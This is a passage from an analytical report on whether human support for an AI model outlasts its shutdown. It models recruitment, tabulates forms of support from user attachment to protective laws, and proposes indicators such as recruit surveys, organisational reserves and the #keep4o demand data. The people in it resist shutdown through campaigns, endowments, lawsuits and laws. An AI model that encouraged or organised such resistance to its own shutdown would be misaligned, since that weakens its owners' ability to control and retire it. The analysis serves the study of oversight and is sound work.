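Even a model that fits the data well may be a poor guide to whether support will last. Three models of the American data gave average reproductive numbers of about 7, 15 and 23. The disagreement didn't matter for Feynman diagrams, because all three numbers are far above the threshold of one, but it would make a forecast useless for a following close to that threshold. Six years of data also could not show whether the diagrams' users or the sceptics would eventually win. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, a 2012 review, advises policymakers that epidemic models are best suited to periods of growth, whereas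 the question after a shutdown is usually how fast support declines.

Campaign events could also change $b$ long after the shutdown. *Modelling the spillover from online engagement to offline protest* (2025) describes a model in which online activity leads to street protest, which leads to more online activity, and cites evidence that each helped to predict the other in the Occupy protests. If AI campaigns work like this, a well-attended vigil could bring in recruits months after anyone last used the AI.

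Together, these studies support using such a model for steady recruitment. They give little help in predicting how much a sudden loss will change recruitment, so the figure of 0.16 for Juno's supporters isn't a reliable forecast.

### What would end each form of support

In the table, shutdown means that the owner has removed the AI from the app and the API and stored the weights.

| Form of support | Is shutdown enough to end it? | What else may be needed |
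|---|---|---|
| Individual attachment | Probably sufficient for most people within a year or two | A substitute they accept, or certainty that the AI will not return |
| Community | Sufficient if members recruit too few people to replace those who leave, and otherwise necessary but insufficient | An answer to the grievance that brings people in |
| Advocacy organisation | Necessary but insufficient if its money comes from the AI's users, and irrelevant if it has other income | A vote by its directors to dissolve it, or an end to its money |
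| Law | Irrelevant | Repeal, expiry or a court ruling |
| Officeholder | Irrelevant during the term | The end of the term, dismissal or defeat at an election |

The judgement about attachment is the least certain, because nobody seems to have followed an AI's former users for two years. Many people lose interest in a chatbot while it is still running, so ending one person's attachment doesn't always require a shutdown. Ending attachment among all its users probably does, because a running AI keeps attracting new people.

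A community can survive a shutdown if the company's behavior gives people a reason to join. The company can't order members to stop meeting, and trying to would give them a stronger grievance. It could instead explain its decision, keep its promises about notice, or offer a replacement that people like. Any of these might lower $b$ or raise $d$, though nobody has measured by how much.

If an organisation exists to save one model, deleting the weights takes away its purpose. It may then close, or find another purpose as the polio foundation did. Which it does probably depends more on its income than on its original aim, because staff with secure salaries have the time and a reason to look for a new purpose.

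If a statute forbids the owner to switch an AI off, the owner can't legally do so until the legislature repeals it. If the statute only requires the owner to store the weights, the owner can take the AI out of use immediately but must still store them afterward.

Shutdown can still matter indirectly to an elected official, who may not win again if the followers who voted for him have lost interest.

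Most followings combine several of these forms, so the attached users may be gone within two years while a small organisation continues for another twenty. Whether the shutdown worked then depends on what the AI's owner was worried about. It would have ended the threat of millions of users pressuring a legislature, but two employees with an endowment might still be enough to bring a lawsuit to get the AI back.

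### Hard to end or impossible to end

Support is not revocable by shutdown if switching the AI off would not end the support within a stated time. It is *irrevocable* only if nobody could end it by any means. For example, a law against deleting a model is not revocable by shutdown, but the legislature can repeal it.

Whether shutting the AI down is enough can depend on how long afterward support is measured. A following that shrinks by 3% a month still has about 70% of its supporters after a year, but under 3% after ten years. The AI's owner could say that shutdown will end nearly all the support, a critic could say that it will have made little difference by the next election, and both could be right.

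Barnett rates public support for AI development as difficult to reverse, and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The same contrast applies to a single AI, because somebody can end an organisation, law or office that supports it, but nobody can recall published weights. If the owner publishes the weights, other people can keep running the AI and attracting new users, so $a$ may never reach zero. People could still lose interest in the AI, but the owner could not make them do so.

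Barnett also warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after they have passed it, so he advises them to act early. This advice is less convincing for a single AI's following. Switching off a useful AI early takes it away from the people who use it, and in the illustration waiting makes shutdown less effective only if members' recruiting grows relative to the rate of leaving. Other changes would also make a following harder to end, such as a large endowment, a protective law or the publication of the weights, but these are mostly public events that an owner or a government can watch for.

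### What could be measured before a shutdown

Campaigners or researchers could ask new supporters how they came to join. Let $s$ be the share who joined through another member. In a following of steady size $s$ equals $b/d$, so if the shutdown changes neither rate, the time in which the following will halve is

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{d\,(1 - s)}$$

With $d$ at 0.15, that is about 7 months if members bring in a third of the recruits, 23 months if four-fifths, and 46 months if nine-tenths. The survey should also record whether the recruits use the AI, because a supporter who wins over friends by showing them a chatbot will find recruiting harder once it is gone. People who joined without ever using the AI are better evidence that recruiting can continue after the AI is shut down.

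Counting views of a campaign's posts is a poor substitute for asking people about their support. The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts and had about 58 million views. Even if every account had joined after seeing someone else's post, the campaign would have needed an average of more than 9,000 views to gain each one.

For an organisation, the most useful figure is the income it would still have if the AI and its developer both disappeared. It would keep receiving gifts from people who don't use the AI and interest on its savings, but would lose any grant from the developer and any fees from an app that runs on the model. Dividing the organisation's reserves by the monthly gap between its costs and its remaining income shows how many months it could last. A volunteer group with almost no costs could last much longer than this estimate if somebody was still willing to do the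 work.

Outages are a brief chance to observe an AI's followers without the AI. If members still hold meetings, raise money and answer newcomers' questions while the service is down, some of the community's activity doesn't depend on contact with the AI. But most outages last only hours, everyone expects the service to return, and many of the members' posts during that time will be complaints about the outage. Longer interruptions would be more informative. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks in June 2026, but it was too new to have a settled following.

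A campaign's demands may also show whether it could continue, because some would still make sense if the model no longer existed. Wu found that 15,947 of the 27,560 #keep4o posts with a demand, or 58%, asked only for things other than access to GPT-4o. Some of those posts still made demands that depended on the model, such as that OpenAI stop changing its behaviour, handle its replacement fairly or preserve it. If every post with one of those demands were among the 15,947, removing them would leave about 6,000, or 22% of posts with a demand. The share whose demands didn't depend on the model is therefore between 22% and 58% if Wu's labels are accurate, but nobody has yet checked the labels for demands.

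A better version of this measure would count people instead of posts and use only what they wrote before the retirement announcement. Researchers could then see whether people with broader aims were still active a year later. There seem to be no published figures on the other three indicators for any AI's following, so it is unknown which of the four best predicts lasting support. Researchers would have to record all four before several models retired and compare them with the support that remained. GPT-4o's removal from the API in January 2027 could be one of those cases, but only if researchers collect the data before then.
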